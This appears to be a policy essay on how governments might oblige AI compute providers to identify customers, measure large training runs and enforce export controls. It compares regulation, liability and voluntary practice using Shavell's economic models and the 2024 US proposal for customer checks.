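# Responsible AI compute provision: choosing between regulation, export controls, liability and voluntary practice

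## What compute providers do and what responsible provision asks of them

A compute provider is a firm that makes large amounts of AI computing power available to others, or to its own AI developers. It fills data centres with AI accelerators (specialised chips, also called GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100), powers and cools them, and lets developers train and run AI models on them. Responsible compute provision loosely means what such a firm does about who uses its chips and for what. A government can require some of these practices by law, make others a condition of exporting the chips, leave others for the courts to judge after something has gone wrong, or leave the whole matter to the companies. The choice depends a good deal on how the business works and what a provider can know.

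### Renting computing power

Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips in one place. Building such a site costs so much up front that many developers rent computing capacity instead. They usually do this through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider keeps the hardware and the customer reaches it over a network and decides what runs on it. Customers commonly pay by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes. The biggest customers sign multi-year contracts.

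Even the best-known AI companies rent most of their computing power from other firms, which could cut off their access. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and Anthropic had about 1.2 million.

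Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a government that wants to know whether a company has trained a model above a certain size mostly has to take the company's word for it, and that developers have growing reasons to give a misleading answer. They interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of a sample of large and small ones to find out what such firms already record. Providers log which chips a customer had, how many and for how long for billing, and customers can hardly tamper with these records. They also log power draw and the traffic between machines to keep the machines running properly, and some log how heavily each chip is used. They keep names, addresses and payment details too, though customers can fake many of these. Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code, training data or model, and they design their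 services to avoid doing so.

Providers can still use the logs to identify what kind of job is running. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a nearly constant load, with regular traffic inside the cluster and little to or from the internet. Misuse of a finished model is much harder to detect. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a customer who uses AI to hunt for software vulnerabilities, and doubts that the computing power this takes is, or will remain, unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice.

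The unit for the size of a job is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A provider can estimate a customer's total from its own billing records:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{utilisation}$$

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it, at 34% utilisation (the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the job reaches). That looks high, because the chip's nominal peak is roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, so about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation. On either figure, very few customers would reach the threshold, and a provider can find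 them by querying its billing system.

A provider can also stop a job, because it controls the accounts and the machines. It can cut off a customer without the customer's cooperation, which a company that sells chips outright cannot do after the sale. Heim and Egan told the US government in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that ordinary billing practice lets a provider monitor and control how much compute each customer uses.

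### Who the providers are and what each one knows

Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS took 26% of the $168 billion cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). AI-specific services make up only about a third of that spending, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Chip ownership is a better guide to who provides AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset misses some owners, so the true share may be somewhat lower. A hyperscaler holds identity,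 billing and machine data on its direct customers, but its AI customers are mixed in with a far larger number who rent web hosting and databases.

A neocloud is a newer, usually smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips. Examples include CoreWeave, which has 2% of the cloud market, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale. All are among the fastest-growing companies on Synergy's list. A neocloud has the technical ability to see as much of its customers' activity as a hyperscaler can, and it has less to sift through because renting chips is nearly its whole business. But it may lack the staff and habits for that work. In a brief on cloud security, the Atlantic Council (2026) warns that newer AI clouds may lack the hyperscalers' mature security operations, and that customers short of chips may put fast access ahead of security.

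Colocation landlords rent out space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. The landlord knows the tenant and can read the electricity meter, but it has no contract with the tenant's customers and ordinarily no login on the machines, so it may not know who is using them. The roles can be split further. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, revised its data-centre authorisations. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule allowed for sites where different parties own the building, guard it, own the hardware, run its digital security and use the computing power. BIS has since rescinded that rule, but such sites still exist.

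Resellers buy capacity from a provider and sell it in their own name, while marketplaces match owners of spare chips with people who want to use them. Both arrangements can split the relevant knowledge between two parties. The reseller may know who the end user is but be unable to see what the machines are doing, while the firm that runs the machines sees the whole workload but knows only the reseller's name. Officials noticed this early, and the identification rules the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 covered foreign resellers of US providers as well as the providers themselves.

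Some AI companies have their own data centres, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, which acquired xAI this year. The provider can then know everything about the workload, but nobody outside the company knows anything about it. Heim and colleagues count such companies as compute providers so that a developer cannot escape a duty by labelling its use "internal". This is sensible, but a firm checking its own laboratory is a weaker safeguard than one checking an unrelated customer. Close partnerships between hyperscalers and outside laboratories raise a milder form of the same concern.

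These types overlap more every year. SpaceX now rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic, itself a very large tenant, has entered Synergy's top ten cloud companies with 2% of the market. A rule that applies to supplying computing power above some amount would therefore last longer than one that names "cloud companies". A significant minority of AI computing power also belongs to owners other than the large cloud companies, frontier developers and Chinese customers that Epoch AI tracks, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who they are.

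### Four capacities and five practices

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers take on a role between governments and AI developers similar to the one airlines and banks play for the state. Airlines keep security plans and passenger records, check identities and deny boarding on the state's behalf, and banks have similar duties when they handle money. Heim and colleagues divide the compute providers' role into four capacities.

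As a *securer*, the provider protects the building, the hardware and the network, and so its customers' models and data. Customers remain responsible for their own accounts and staff. Heim and colleagues judge current security adequate against opportunistic attackers when the customer does its part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. As a *record keeper*, the provider stores high-level information about customers and their usage, which it largely does already. These records can link a workload to a real person or company after an incident.

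As a *verifier*, the provider also checks that the customer is who it claims to be, that the job is the kind it declared, and that the amount of computing matches. The identity check looks feasible with enough rigour, and the other two look feasible for very large jobs. The provider cannot check finer details, such as which data went into a model, without looking at confidential code and data, although new chip features may one day let customers prove such details without disclosing the rest. Lastly, as an *enforcer*, the provider denies, limits or withdraws access. It can already do this to an account, but doing it to a particular model is harder because the provider usually cannot tell which model is running.

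Heim and colleagues deliberately separate verification from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer on a police tip without verifying anything itself, or it might discover a violation and report it without cutting the customer off. They offer the scheme as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy, and it has clear weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that each provider's records cover only its own services and miss companies that run their own chips on their own premises. Critics also object that checks on customers conflict with privacy law. Heim and colleagues reply that rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals far more than companies, and that the customers in question are a handful of large corporations. That reply holds for frontier training but becomes less convincing as the threshold for checks is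 lowered.

The capacities describe what a provider can do, but deciding what to require of it means splitting some of them, which gives five practices. Record keeping and verification both serve two tasks, identifying the customer and measuring how much it computes. These tasks need separate treatment because a customer can evade the first by using a front company and the second by spreading its work around. Enforcement also splits in two, since a provider may choose to refuse some customers but must refuse those that export law bars it from serving.

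| Practice | Capacities behind it | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers and owners | Record keeper, verifier | Establishes who the customer is, who ultimately owns or controls it, and what it wants the chips for |
| Measuring and reporting large workloads | Record keeper, verifier | Estimates the FLOP a customer uses and reports totals above a set level |
| Securing facilities and models | Securer | Protects sites, hardware and networks, and the models on them |
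| Refusing or ending service | Enforcer | Turns a customer away, limits its chips or closes its account |
| Keeping controlled chips from restricted customers | Verifier, enforcer | Checks the customer's ultimate parent and withholds access where export law forbids it |

The first practice is called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, after the banking rules, and the ultimate owner is called the beneficial owner. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) urged the US government to adopt such checks for AI computing, as Microsoft had already suggested. In the last row, "restricted customer" means only a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

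### One rental under four instruments

Suppose a neocloud with a data centre outside the United States receives a request for 1,000 H100s for 90 days. The customer is a company registered last month, with a director and a bank account but no track record.

Domestic regulation is the law that a country makes for firms operating on its territory, usually with a regulator that can inspect and fine them. It can cover every customer, local or foreign, and can require action before anything has gone wrong. An identification rule would require the neocloud to find out who is behind the new company before giving it access, and to keep the evidence. A duty to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP would not affect the deal, because 1,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would need nine to fifteen years to reach that total.

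Export controls restrict where goods, software and technology may go and who may use them. The American controls, the Export Administration Regulations, can bind whoever holds a chip long after it has left the United States. Under an end-use control, the planned use of an item helps determine whether its holder needs a licence. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence where a data centre gives a restricted customer access to chips with a combined total processing performance, the official measure of computing power, of more than 12 million units (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). TechCrunch estimates that this is about 750 H100s (cited in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The neocloud therefore needs a licence for the 1,000 chips if the new company's ultimate parent is headquartered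 in China, but this control does not apply if the parent is headquartered in France.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm. A court imposes it after the event, typically by asking whether the provider took reasonable care, so nothing need happen on the day of signing. A legislature can add a safe harbour, which protects a provider that met stated conditions. If the customer used its 1,000 chips to attack a hospital's computers, the neocloud's file on the customer would become evidence, and an empty file would count against it. The prospect of that lawsuit may lead the neocloud to question the customer before signing, but only if it expects somebody to trace the attack back to its machines.

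Voluntary practice covers whatever a provider does without being legally required to, including its own rules for accepting customers, its terms of service, industry standards and public promises. The neocloud might decline a customer without a history, or offer it 50 chips for a month and see how it behaves. But refusing means giving up the revenue from 2.16 million GPU-hours, and the customer could still rent 500 chips from each of two other neoclouds, neither of which would know about the other order.

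## What decides which instrument suits a practice

The theory of choosing between regulation and liability developed around cases involving drivers, factories and faulty products. It applies fairly well to compute providers, but they complicate it because, unlike a polluting factory, they usually contribute to harm by supplying someone else who causes it.

### Shavell's four conditions

In the standard comparison, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School named four conditions that decide whether courts or regulators control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

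A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts much of the argument into equations. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the firm picks the *x* that minimises

$$x + p(x)\,h$$

At that point one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. But a firm that fears only the courts minimises something else:

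$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y)$$

Here *q* is the probability that somebody sues after the harm and *y* is what the firm owns. If a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the two expressions are equal, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. If a suit is uncertain or the firm can't pay in full, the firm takes too little care.

Differences in knowledge usually favour liability over regulation, because firms usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does. A regulator that cannot tell risky firms from safe ones can do no better than set a single standard to suit the average firm, so safe firms spend too much on care and risky ones too little. Uniform rules on whom a neocloud may serve have this drawback, since the neocloud knows far more about each of its customers than any official does. But sometimes the state knows more. Shavell extends the model to a danger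 that only the regulator can see, in which case a rule can correct firms that underestimate it. For example, an intelligence service may have identified a customer as a front company when the provider has not.

Ability to pay matters because a firm has no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm that exceeds its assets, and a small neocloud could easily have too few assets to cover the harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists several remedies, including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation, criminal liability and vicarious liability. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for harm done by another party that it has some control over. It suits compute rental rather well, because the customer may be a shell company with no money and the provider can cut off its access.

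A firm may escape suit because nobody can trace the harm to it, or because the harm is spread so widely that no victim has enough at stake. Both could happen with rented computing power. Victims also sue to recover money, not to deter other firms, so some useful suits are never brought. In Shavell's example, a precaution would certainly prevent the harm and cost a hundredth as much, but the firm doesn't take it because suing would cost more than the harm and so nobody would sue.

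Courts could make up for the attacks that victims fail to trace by raising damages to *h*/*q*, the harm divided by the probability of tracing it to the provider. If victims trace one attack in four, the provider should pay four times the harm for each attack traced. But quadrupling the damages also makes it more likely that the provider cannot pay them.

Liability has an initial advantage in administrative cost because courts look only at cases where harm has occurred, while regulators inspect firms whether or not anything has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) argues that courts should therefore examine a firm's behaviour in more detail than regulators do. Each case is expensive, though. Estimates he cites in *Liability for Accidents* put administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. The advantage also shrinks for a duty that covers very few customers, such as reporting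 the largest training runs, because a regulator has little to inspect.

The model assumes that a firm pays for all the harm it causes. Courts more often apply a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell shows that under this rule a firm still takes the right amount of care if courts set the standard correctly, but does too much of the risky activity. A neocloud that ran every reasonable check would owe nothing for the attacks that got past them, so it would have no reason to take on fewer risky customers.

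In the 1984 article, Shavell concludes that existing law broadly follows the four conditions. Legislatures leave ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Compute provision is like an ordinary accident in that the provider knows its own customers best, and like pollution in that the harm may be large and hard to trace. This is a reasonable case for rules that apply in advance, at least where the possible harm is very large, but it does not settle which practices the rules should cover.

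### When firms comply

Regulation and export controls both rely on penalties. A firm that cares only about money gains nothing by breaking a rule when

$$\text{probability of detection} \times \text{penalty} > \text{gain from the violation}$$

Suppose a provider could make 5 million dollars by renting chips to a customer it may not serve, and the authorities catch one such deal in ten. A fine of 20 million dollars has an expected cost of only 2 million, so the deal is still profitable on average. To deter it, the authorities would have to raise the fine above 50 million dollars (5 million divided by 0.10) or keep the fine at 20 million and catch more than one deal in four. If they catch only one deal in fifty, the fine has to exceed 250 million. Judging whether the maximum penalties in export law are high enough to deter violations therefore requires an estimate of how often BIS catches violators.

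A provider's gain from serving a barred customer is the extra profit over what the chips would earn from a lawful one. When chips are scarce, the provider can rent them to someone else, so the barred customer has to offer a premium to make the violation worthwhile. In a glut, the chips might otherwise sit idle, so the gain is nearly the whole contract. Enforcement that was adequate during a shortage may therefore fail once chips are plentiful.

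Sometimes a firm would lose by not complying, so it complies without any penalty. Shavell describes this happening when the people at risk are the firm's own customers. Customers who understand the risk perfectly pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the firm the right incentive even without liability. The incentive weakens if they misjudge the risk. A developer renting 20,000 chips can press the provider about the building's security, and has reason to, because its own model could be stolen. A hospital that another customer attacks using rented chips never chose the provider and has no such influence over it.

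The best-known theory of how governments can use self-regulation comes from Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*. They argue that a regulator should play tit-for-tat, cooperating with firms that cooperate, punishing those that do not, and forgiving them when they improve. Its responses form an *enforcement pyramid*, with persuasion at the base and harsher, less frequent measures towards the top. For a compute provider, the steps might be a letter asking about a customer, a formal warning, a fine and finally a ban on buying more controlled chips. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds that the regulator should return to milder measures once the firm cooperates.

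Ayres and Braithwaite expect a regulator that can escalate to severe sanctions to get more compliance and to need those sanctions less often. If they are right, an industry's voluntary promises depend partly on laws that officials seldom use. But the threat has to be believable, and it can weaken or return from one administration to the next. They report that the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, imposed four penalties above $100,000 under President Carter, none in President Reagan's first term and 57 in his second.

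They also describe a second pyramid, for the style of regulation, which runs from self-regulation up to detailed government commands. *Enforced self-regulation* lies between the two. Each firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state steps in when the firm fails to enforce them. This would ease Shavell's problem of the single standard, because a hyperscaler, a colocation landlord and a marketplace could each write rules for what they can see.

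Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that regulators who work closely with an industry may end up serving it. They propose giving citizens' groups a formal part in the process, but that seems harder to arrange for cloud contracts, which are confidential, than for nursing homes, where Braithwaite did much of his research. The pyramid also works only if the regulator notices that a firm is not cooperating. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, point to extensive research on how inspectors negotiate once on site, but with compute providers, much of the difficulty is in working out which site to visit.

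### Why export controls fit domestic safety badly

Export controls suit a government that wants to keep a particular chip from a particular foreign user, because it can block the export by withholding a licence. They also give the United States some influence over data centres in countries where it cannot make laws.

A domestic safety duty serves a different purpose from export controls. If an American start-up rents American chips in Ohio and uses them recklessly, there is ordinarily no export to license, because nothing leaves the country and no foreigner gains access. Export controls can miss reckless use abroad too, because the new remote-access rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of how recklessly the customer intends to use the chips.

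Executive Order 14110 had a similar gap, although its customer checks were not an export control. It provided for checks on foreign customers only. Heim and colleagues proposed extending them to domestic customers who use frontier-scale computing power, because safety risks can also arise at home.

BIS can use export controls to impose some safety duties by attaching conditions to a licence, such as a security standard for a foreign data centre. But these duties apply only to firms that need a licence, and they lose their effect if buyers can get comparable chips elsewhere. If a legislature wants every provider on its territory to keep records or report large workloads, it does better to require this directly.

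### Five tests

Shavell's conditions, the deterrence condition and the theory of self-regulation can be boiled down to five questions to ask about any practice.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider benefit from the practice itself? | Voluntary practice may be enough | The provider needs a legal duty or the threat of a lawsuit |
| Can an outsider check compliance? | A regulator can enforce a rule | A rule mostly produces paperwork |
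| Can harm be traced and paid for? | Liability can do much of the work | Rules have to apply before any harm occurs |
| Does the risk lie abroad? | Export controls may reach it | Domestic law is the natural tool |
| Can a customer simply switch provider? | The duty has to bind all providers | One provider's refusal can be effective |

*Benefit* is a matter of degree for almost every practice, so it matters how much of the total benefit the provider gets. For example, a provider gains from good security only until it has protected its own business. If a theft would hurt the public far more than the firm, the provider will invest too little in security.

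How easy a duty is to *check* depends heavily on how the legislature writes it. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out that developers can estimate training compute in advance and others can verify it afterwards. A duty to report workloads above a certain size is therefore easier to police than a duty to treat customers with "appropriate caution". But someone still has to police it, and Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that neither the US executive order nor the EU's AI Act had developed practical means of catching violations, such as randomised inspections.

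*Tracing and payment* combines two of Shavell's conditions because liability needs both. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable. This could help a victim show that a defendant was careless, but the victim would first have to identify who caused the harm.

The *location* test covers both the user and the chips, which may be in different countries. If a foreign customer rents chips in Virginia, domestic law already binds the provider, so export controls add something only if the aim is to deny that customer use of the chips. Export controls matter more when the chips are also abroad.

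Good intentions may not be enough when customers can *switch* providers. The neocloud that declines the 1,000-chip order loses business if its rivals accept it, and a rule that binds them all removes that disadvantage. Customers can also switch to providers in other countries. Heim and colleagues think oversight through compute providers will succeed only if many governments adopt it, because AI work will otherwise move to countries with laxer rules.

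One answer can outweigh the others. For example, a practice that nobody can check from outside is a poor candidate for a mandate even if the other answers favour one. Shavell's two remaining conditions, knowledge and administrative cost, matter more for how detailed a rule should be than for whether to have one.

### Whether governments have to choose at all

Ayres and Braithwaite would object to choosing between instruments. They argue that private and public regulation always depend on each other, so the sensible question is how to mix them. Shavell's model gives this objection some support. He finds that when suits are uncertain or firms cannot pay in full, using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone, because the threat of suits pushes the riskiest firms beyond the regulator's minimum.

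An invented example shows how much this is worth. Low-risk and high-risk providers are equally common. A low-risk provider's customers could do 49 million dollars of harm, and a high-risk provider's customers could do 289 million. A provider that spends *x* million dollars on care cuts the probability of harm to 1/(1 + *x*). Ideally the low-risk provider would spend 6 million and the high-risk one 16 million, but the regulator cannot tell them apart. Both could pay any damages in full. The table gives the average cost per provider, care plus expected harm, in millions of dollars.

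| Instrument | Victims sue in 64% of cases | Victims sue in 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Liability alone | 23.6 | 29.0 |
| Both together | 23.4 | 25.0 |

Without liability, the best single standard requires each provider to spend 12 million dollars on care, twice what the low-risk provider should spend. If victims sue in 64% of cases, fear of damages leads the high-risk provider to spend 12.6 million, so the regulator can lower the standard to 6 million and rely on liability for the rest. If victims sue in only 25% of cases, that fear leads the high-risk provider to spend only 7.5 million, so the regulator has to return to the 12 million standard and liability doesn't increase spending on care any further.

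The instruments can work together, as the objection says, but a government still has to decide which one carries the main duty for each practice and whether a second is worth its cost. In this example, adding a second instrument saves at most 0.2 million dollars compared with using the better one alone, before the cost of inspectors or lawyers. Picking the wrong single instrument costs 1.4 million dollars in one case and 4 million in the other. Different numbers would give a different balance.

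Instruments also need to be combined carefully, because one can weaken another. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that uncertainty caused by courts' mistakes discourages firms from useful activity. They conclude that firms that meet a safety standard should sometimes be exempt from liability and sometimes only pay less. Liability may discourage firms less than this suggests. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* cites a study in which liability costs reduced research and development only when they were very high, and encouraged it when they were low to moderate.

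A full safe harbour would also undo the division of labour in the example. The high-risk provider would cut its spending from 12.6 million to 6 million once meeting the 6-million standard protected it from lawsuits. The average cost would then rise to 30.1 million, higher than any average in the table. A legislature that grants full protection has to set the standard as high as it would if nobody could sue.

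## Identifying customers and their owners

Most of a compute provider's other duties depend on knowing who the customer is. If the neocloud with the order for 1,000 H100s has only a company name and a bank account, it cannot turn away a front company or later help investigators find the company's owner. Banks have dealt with this problem for decades, and most proposals for compute providers borrow their procedures for checking customers.

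### The steps of a check

The neocloud first checks that the company exists. It asks for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of the directors and senior managers, then compares the answers with a government registry because a customer could give false answers. In this case the registry would confirm that the company was formed last month, but the neocloud would still know almost nothing about who is behind it.

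The neocloud next looks for the customer's beneficial owners. American rules usually define a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. Suppose a woman owns 51% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 40% of the customer. Her share of the customer is only 20.4% (0.51 × 0.40). But she can outvote everyone else in the holding company, so she controls its whole 40% stake and counts as a beneficial owner. If the customer instead had five partners with 20% each, they would all be below the 25% threshold, and the neocloud would have to ask which of them runs the company.

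The provider then screens the names against official lists, such as the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Dates of birth and aliases help distinguish a sanctioned person from somebody with the same name. Screening finds only people and organisations that a government has already identified. A month-old company is unlikely to be on a list, although its owner might be.

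The neocloud also asks what the chips are for. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim concede that providers will struggle to verify the answer. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest comparing the stated purpose with the order, because training and everyday use of a model tend to need different clusters and networking. A customer who claims to be running a small chatbot but orders 1,000 tightly connected chips would need to explain the mismatch.

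A company's ownership can change soon after it passes the check, so the provider has to repeat parts of the check when a new owner appears, when the order exceeds what the stated project needs, or when the company's usage no longer matches that project. The provider also keeps a record of the evidence it saw, how it tested that evidence and how it resolved any discrepancies.

Providers have generally done much less than this. Companies that answered a Commerce Department consultation in 2021 reported no standard set of customer data, although providers normally required an email address and a payment method. Very large orders get more attention because, as Egan and Heim point out, a customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team, which wants to be sure of getting paid. But the team can confirm that the customer is able to pay without finding out where the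 money comes from.

### Egan and Heim's threshold

Egan and Heim would reserve the full check for customers whose total computation reaches the amount developers used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Running it on somebody renting one chip for a weekend would be wasteful. They cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the check. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because most customers use either far less computing power than a frontier developer or at least as much.

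This check would miss the neocloud's mysterious customer. At 34% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the customer would reach only about 13% of the threshold by the end of its contract, well short of the first warning. Egan and Heim accept that some dangerous models need little computing power, but argue that a threshold low enough to catch them all would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They suggest a second tier, with light checks on all cloud customers and full checks only on the largest.

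Above the threshold, providers would report customers that match a government-defined "high-risk" profile. The possible warning signs include:

- a place on the sanctions list or the Entity List;
- owners, directors or internet addresses in a country of concern, or large data flows to and from one;
- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for far more computing power than the current leading models need.

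Some of these criteria would flag many innocent customers. A director's post at a Chinese university would count as a warning sign, and any laboratory planning a record training run would meet the last criterion. The profile is therefore more useful for deciding whom to examine closely than whom to refuse. Egan and Heim would change export rules to forbid unlicensed service above the threshold only to companies on the Entity List.

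Egan and Heim also draw lessons from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by splitting their money into smaller deposits, a practice called *structuring*. A compute customer could do the same with several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share customer information, perhaps using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This would expose a customer that rents 500 chips from each of two neoclouds under one name. If the customer used a different shell company for each order, the method would work only if both neoclouds had identified the same owner. Competitors who share customer information also risk breaking antitrust law, so the scheme would need official guidance or a statutory exemption.

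The other lesson concerns enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. This is roughly what the deterrence condition predicts when the probability of a penalty rises from almost zero. But Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, and they hope to avoid a similar burden by covering very few customers.

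### The federal proposal of 2024

The US government's attempt to mandate identity checks began as a response to foreign hackers, who could rent American servers, launch an attack and move to new servers before investigators obtained any records. In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to propose a requirement that providers check the identity of foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 extended the requirement to foreign resellers and separately called for reports on foreigners' large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both orders' requirements in one proposed rule.

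The proposed rule would have covered American IaaS providers and resellers of any size. BIS defined IaaS broadly, including free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks. But it excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, after companies argued that including them would exceed the first order. An American neocloud with a data centre abroad would therefore have had to check its foreign customers if it ran the service directly, but not if a local subsidiary did. A colocation landlord whose tenants bring their own chips also seems to fall outside the definition, because the tenants control the hardware.

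Each provider would have written its own Customer Identification Program and collected at least the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. BIS left out national identity numbers, which it thought too burdensome to verify. It also left out the customer's purpose, so a provider could have met the minimum requirements without asking what a customer planned to do with 1,000 AI chips.

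Providers would have had to collect this information from everyone but verify it only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using the 25% test. They could have chosen their methods as long as they formed "a reasonable belief" about who each person was. If verification failed, they would have had to follow a set procedure, which could mean refusing, monitoring or closing the account. They would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Every year they would also have certified their compliance and told BIS how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

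BIS tried to hold foreign resellers to requirements like those for the firms that run the machines. A provider could work only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent programme, and it had to give BIS a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If it received evidence that a reseller was not complying, it had 30 days to end the relationship. Making a provider inspect its own resellers is awkward, but American regulators have few other ways to reach a reseller in another country.

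A provider could seek an exemption from customer identification by showing that it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The exemption resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* reports work on a version in which a consortium of providers would run such programmes. Companies objected more to the exemption's terms than to the idea. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), complained that few firms would risk investing in an exemption because the government could revoke it at any time without notice or appeal.

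#### What it would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated the annual cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many firms it was regulating. The lower figure is based on 25 providers. The upper figure, about $93,000 per firm, includes another 1,812 telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them probably didn't resell IaaS.

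BIS expected one check to take about 20 minutes and cost $39. It assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check. This looks much too low for a hyperscaler that lets people around the world sign up online. At $39 each, checking a million such accounts would cost $39 million. That rate would also hardly pay for tracing an owner through several holding companies. BIS did not quantify the benefits because it lacked data on how much harm the checks would prevent.

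#### The objections

Both executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control certain foreign transactions during an emergency. CCIA, an industry group, argued that the rule would make providers examine every customer to find the foreign ones, and that Congress had not authorised checks on purely American transactions. Whether or not a court would have agreed, this is a good reason to put a mandate in an ordinary statute, where Congress could explicitly cover domestic customers.

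Critics also doubted that the checks would stop anyone. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that state-backed hackers would use stolen credentials and pass as Americans. The design was vulnerable to this because providers did not have to verify customers they believed were American. The Chamber wanted to limit the checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt those from allies and major trading partners. Those checks would be no harder to evade, since a front company could register in an exempt country.

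The i2Coalition, an association of mostly small and medium-sized internet infrastructure companies, called the proposal costly and disruptive. CCIA predicted that providers would withdraw free security services that small businesses and charities rely on. It also warned that the rule could conflict with privacy laws and that foreign governments might copy it to identify dissidents and journalists.

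Most of these objections are strongest against checks on millions of small accounts. A hacker who needs one cheap server for an afternoon can use a stolen identity and disappear. Renting 1,000 H100s for three months usually means negotiating a contract, paying millions of dollars and staying in contact with the provider, so the provider has many more chances to notice a false identity. For large orders, the Chamber's comparison with banking is harder to dismiss than the other objections. Voci pointed out that banks work under international identification standards, while foreign cloud companies generally do not verify identities, so a strict American rule could send customers abroad.

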